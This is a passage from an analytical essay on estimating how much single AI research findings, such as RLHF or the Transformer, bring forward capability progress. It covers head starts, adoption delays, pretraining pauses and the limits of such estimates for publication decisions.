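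A finding can also be worth more at larger scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson (2026) gives an invented example in which mixture-of-experts multiplies effective compute by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. At a g of 15, those gains equal 13 days and six months of progress, respectively.

### An early discovery gives a temporary lead

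The last row of the table changes the kind of answer as well as its size. Suppose the university group publishes on 1 January, and another group would have published the same finding on 1 July. A level of capability that developers would otherwise have reached on 1 April then arrives around 26 March. A level due the following year arrives on the day it would have arrived anyway, because by then everyone would have had the finding in either case. (This ignores the time developers take to adopt it, which shifts both dates.)

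A finding cannot make any capability arrive earlier by more than its head start, which is the time until others would have made the same finding. Ho and colleagues estimate a gain of 7.2 for the Transformer, which is worth almost nine months at a g of 15. But if others would have invented the Transformer three months later, its invention brought no capability forward by more than three months.

Developers also settle most of a recipe before a large training run begins, so a later finding usually has to wait for the next run. If a company starts one such run a year, a finding with a six-month head start has an even chance of reaching a run that would otherwise have gone without it.

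Some of the lead can become permanent if better models speed up research. If the finding makes all AI research 0.5% faster during those six months, the field ends the period about 0.9 days ahead and keeps that lead after the rediscovery. The effect is small in this example, but it grows with the share of research that AI does.

Long delays between discovery and use can erase a head start. The LessWrong commenter gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that this kind of delay explains much of the sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together, and gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining over those two years. gw treats this as the default explanation rather than an established fact. If it is right, a 2024 finding with a six-month head start could have added nothing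 to OpenAI's pretraining, since others would have found it long before OpenAI used it.

Limits on training could cause similar delays. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a proposal to stop developers from training models below an agreed pretraining loss. Companies would keep making findings they couldn't yet use. These could leak to other developers, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit ended. A limit lasting more than six months would remove the hypothetical finding's direct contribution, although the finding would still be part of the jump when the limit ended.

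### How soon would others have found it?

The length of the head start is the hardest number to estimate, and there is little systematic evidence on simultaneous discovery in machine learning. One indirect approach is to estimate how many groups had the means to make a finding.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and the models they were based on. For each one, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the speed of the hardware. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than GPT-2's training run, and about half with hardware no faster than eight H100 chips.

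The experiments in the original Transformer paper took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, slightly less compute than the nanochat run that cost $73 in 2026. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they perform the same calculation more efficiently and researchers can confirm that the answer is unchanged without training a model. But some of these nine need a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which divides a model's training among many chips, required a cluster capable of 5 × 10^16 operations per second.

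Low requirements mean that many groups could have made a finding, which makes a long head start less likely, but they don't show that anyone else was about to make it. Barnett counts only the experiments in the final paper, leaving out failed attempts, the earlier research that the paper builds on, and later tests at larger scale. The catalog also leaves out findings that companies such as OpenAI and Google don't publish.

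Access may be narrowing, because among innovations that needed a measurable amount of compute, the requirement grew 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4). If that continued, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which would exclude most universities. Barnett mainly asks whether limits on compute would slow algorithmic progress, and concludes that they probably wouldn't slow it dramatically on their own. Barnett leaves the compute-equivalent gain of each innovation to future work, so the catalog can't show whether the findings that took little compute were also less valuable.

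Barnett's bibliography includes two closely related findings. Rabe and Staats published a memory-efficient way to calculate exact attention in 2021, and Dao and colleagues published FlashAttention in 2022. Both methods avoid storing the full table of comparisons between tokens, but FlashAttention was also much faster. An estimate should therefore credit FlashAttention with the added speed, but not with all the memory it saves.

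As Forethought argues, growth in compute probably shortens the head start for findings that depend on scale, because larger runs make them easier to notice. The findings with the largest eventual gains may therefore be ones that somebody would have made anyway before those gains arrived.

### Findings that companies already had

A company may make a finding years before anyone publishes it. Publication then adds nothing to that company's models, though it helps competitors. If a third of the hypothetical finding's adopters were already using it privately, publication would affect a third of frontier training instead of half, and the average lead would fall from six days to four.

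Outsiders can rarely tell whether a published finding was new to the frontier. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14–18% of the differences in models' scores to the company that made them. That suggests private advantages, but it doesn't show how often two companies have made the same discovery. Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining loss curve in December 2026 in response to OpenAI's, noting that companies rarely share such data. Even these curves show only combined progress. To identify which findings were new, outsiders would need dated records of the companies' internal experiments.

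### Findings that make others possible

The conversion gives no credit to a finding with a measured gain of 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. That is wrong for changes such as ZeRO, without which some models wouldn't fit on the available hardware. The conversion can also undervalue a finding with a small gain if later findings build on it.

Suppose the hypothetical change to attention makes possible a second change, worth 1.2 at frontier scale, that researchers find three months later. The same developers adopt both. Others would still have made the original finding after six months, and the follow-up three months after that. The average lead then changes as follows:

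| Months after publication | What the early discovery adds | Average lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | The original change | 6 days |
| 3–6 | The original change and the follow-up | 19 days |
| 6–9 | The follow-up only | 12 days |
| After 9 | Nothing | None |

The total benefit, measured as days of lead multiplied by how long the lead lasts, nearly triples, though the lead is still temporary. Giving the original finding all of this credit and the follow-up full credit for its own gain would count some of the benefit twice. A Shapley calculation could divide the joint gain, but it would require knowing which later findings depended on the first.

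### Christiano's estimate for human feedback

Some researchers have tried to estimate such contributions for real work. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind InstructGPT. Christiano (2023) explains in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that the work was meant to help align AI with human intentions, but that critics objected that it also made AI more useful and so sped up its development.

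Christiano made a "wild" guess that this work, together with early language-model training at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

A direct conversion gives a very different figure from Christiano's guess. At a g of 15, InstructGPT's gain of at least 130 from reinforcement learning equals at least 1.8 years of progress. Christiano's guess covers one person's part in the work, so the two figures aren't estimates of the same thing. The conversion also treats raters' preferences as if they were general capability, and it assumes that nobody would have used another method.

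Christiano argued that training on written examples worked nearly as well. If so, that substitute is the right comparison. A substitute worth 1.05 at frontier scale would cut the hypothetical finding's lead from six days to about three.

One critic disputed this in the comments on the essay, pointing to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that seemed to have been trained without RLHF and behaved much worse than ChatGPT. This is useful evidence only if an outsider's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot is right. Comparisons between two OpenAI models, one trained on highly rated responses and the other with reinforcement learning, suggested a smaller difference. But OpenAI may have changed the pretraining data at the same time, which could also have affected the results.

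The two sides also disagreed about who else would have developed the method. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team built ChatGPT, would have developed it or something equally good, since Schulman had specialized in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after GPT-3. The critic replied that Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialization. Neither side could settle the question with data, although the answer largely determines the size of the contribution.

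The critic proposed that research can also advance capabilities by attracting investment. In the critic's view, ChatGPT's success brought about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, and RLHF deserved most of the credit. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, so the increase was 2–5%. A respondent estimated that an increase of that size would bring forward human-level AI by one to two weeks if it lasted, and by less than a week if it was for a single year. The critic thought this money would speed up AI more per dollar than most investment. A compute-equivalent gain would not measure this effect of investment.

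Christiano also objected that if every important event received this much credit, the credits would add up to far more than all the variation in AI investment. This objection is weaker than it sounds because, as another comment pointed out, the variances of independent causes add up, not the sizes of their effects. A hundred independent causes that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical variation of $100 billion rather than $1 trillion.

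When another commenter argued that RLHF made no net difference if others would have developed it anyway, the reply was that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering. This effect is again the temporary lead, which could plausibly be a few days. Christiano's number is still a guess, and he gives no separate estimate for each step.

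### A six-week delay worth two or three days

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used an explicit model to make a similar conversion in December 2026. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its other research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days in the group's model. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

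Only about 5–7% of the delay therefore carries through to the outcome, partly because work on algorithms, data and post-training continues while a pretraining run is delayed. The same reasoning applies to a finding that arrives early, since many other inputs to progress don't change.

A different kind of delay has a much larger effect in the same model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model for AI research. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37.

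A day of waiting therefore causes a delay of more than two days in one case and about an hour and a half in the other. The waiting period has the larger effect because it applies to every new model and slows the loop in which AI improves AI, while the pretraining delay happens once. By analogy, a finding that permanently speeds up research could be worth far more than one that makes a single generation of models cheaper to train, even if both have the same measured gain.

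Both sets of waiting-period estimates depend on the same model of how AI progress will accelerate, so they aren't independent. Lifland also describes the distributions around the medians as wide.

An estimate of a finding's contribution has to specify whether it measures the change in a company's position in a race or the change in the date at which someone develops a dangerous capability, because the first can change by weeks while the second changes by days. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That reason concerns a company's position, so the small estimate need not conflict with his view.

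### Can the result guide decisions about single papers?

A researcher might want such an estimate before publishing a safety technique that also makes training more efficient. Even a crude calculation can rule out a large direct effect. At a g of 15, a gain of 1% is worth 1.3 days before any corrections. Unless the finding makes others possible or attracts investment, the researcher can weigh a day or so of acceleration against the expected safety benefit. Christiano's argument has this form, and it would still hold if the estimate were off several-fold.

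The case against making such an estimate is that the errors multiply. Suppose the hypothetical finding keeps its full gain of 1.3, every developer adopts it, and nobody else would have found it for two years. The lead is then 35 days and lasts 24 months. With a gain of 1.05, adoption by a fifth of frontier training, a g of 50 and a head start of one month, the lead is less than a day and lasts one month. If contribution is measured as the lead multiplied by its duration, the first is over 900 times the second, and someone reading the paper on the day it was published might have trouble ruling out either.

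Measurements alone are often too noisy. Reflection AI couldn't reliably detect gains below 5%, and a 5% gain is worth almost seven days at a g of 15. A corrected estimate of six days is therefore within the uncertainty of a good experiment.

Another problem is that a rule calibrated on ordinary papers would be right about nearly all of them but could still miss most of the progress, which can come from rare, very valuable findings. The Transformer, for example, accounts for most of the progress in Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, but nobody could have inferred that from its 9-fold gain in translation in 2017.

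The calculation is useful for rejecting claims that a small, easily duplicated improvement changed the course of AI, but it is too imprecise to rank papers whose estimated contributions differ by less than about tenfold.

An estimate of one paper's head start also can't be reused for decisions that cover many papers. If two groups are about to publish the same finding in the same week, withholding either paper alone would make almost no difference, but if both are withheld, the finding may not appear for a year. A journal, funder or government that sets a rule for the whole field therefore has to estimate how long the finding would take to appear if every affected group followed the rule, which could be far longer than any one group's head start.
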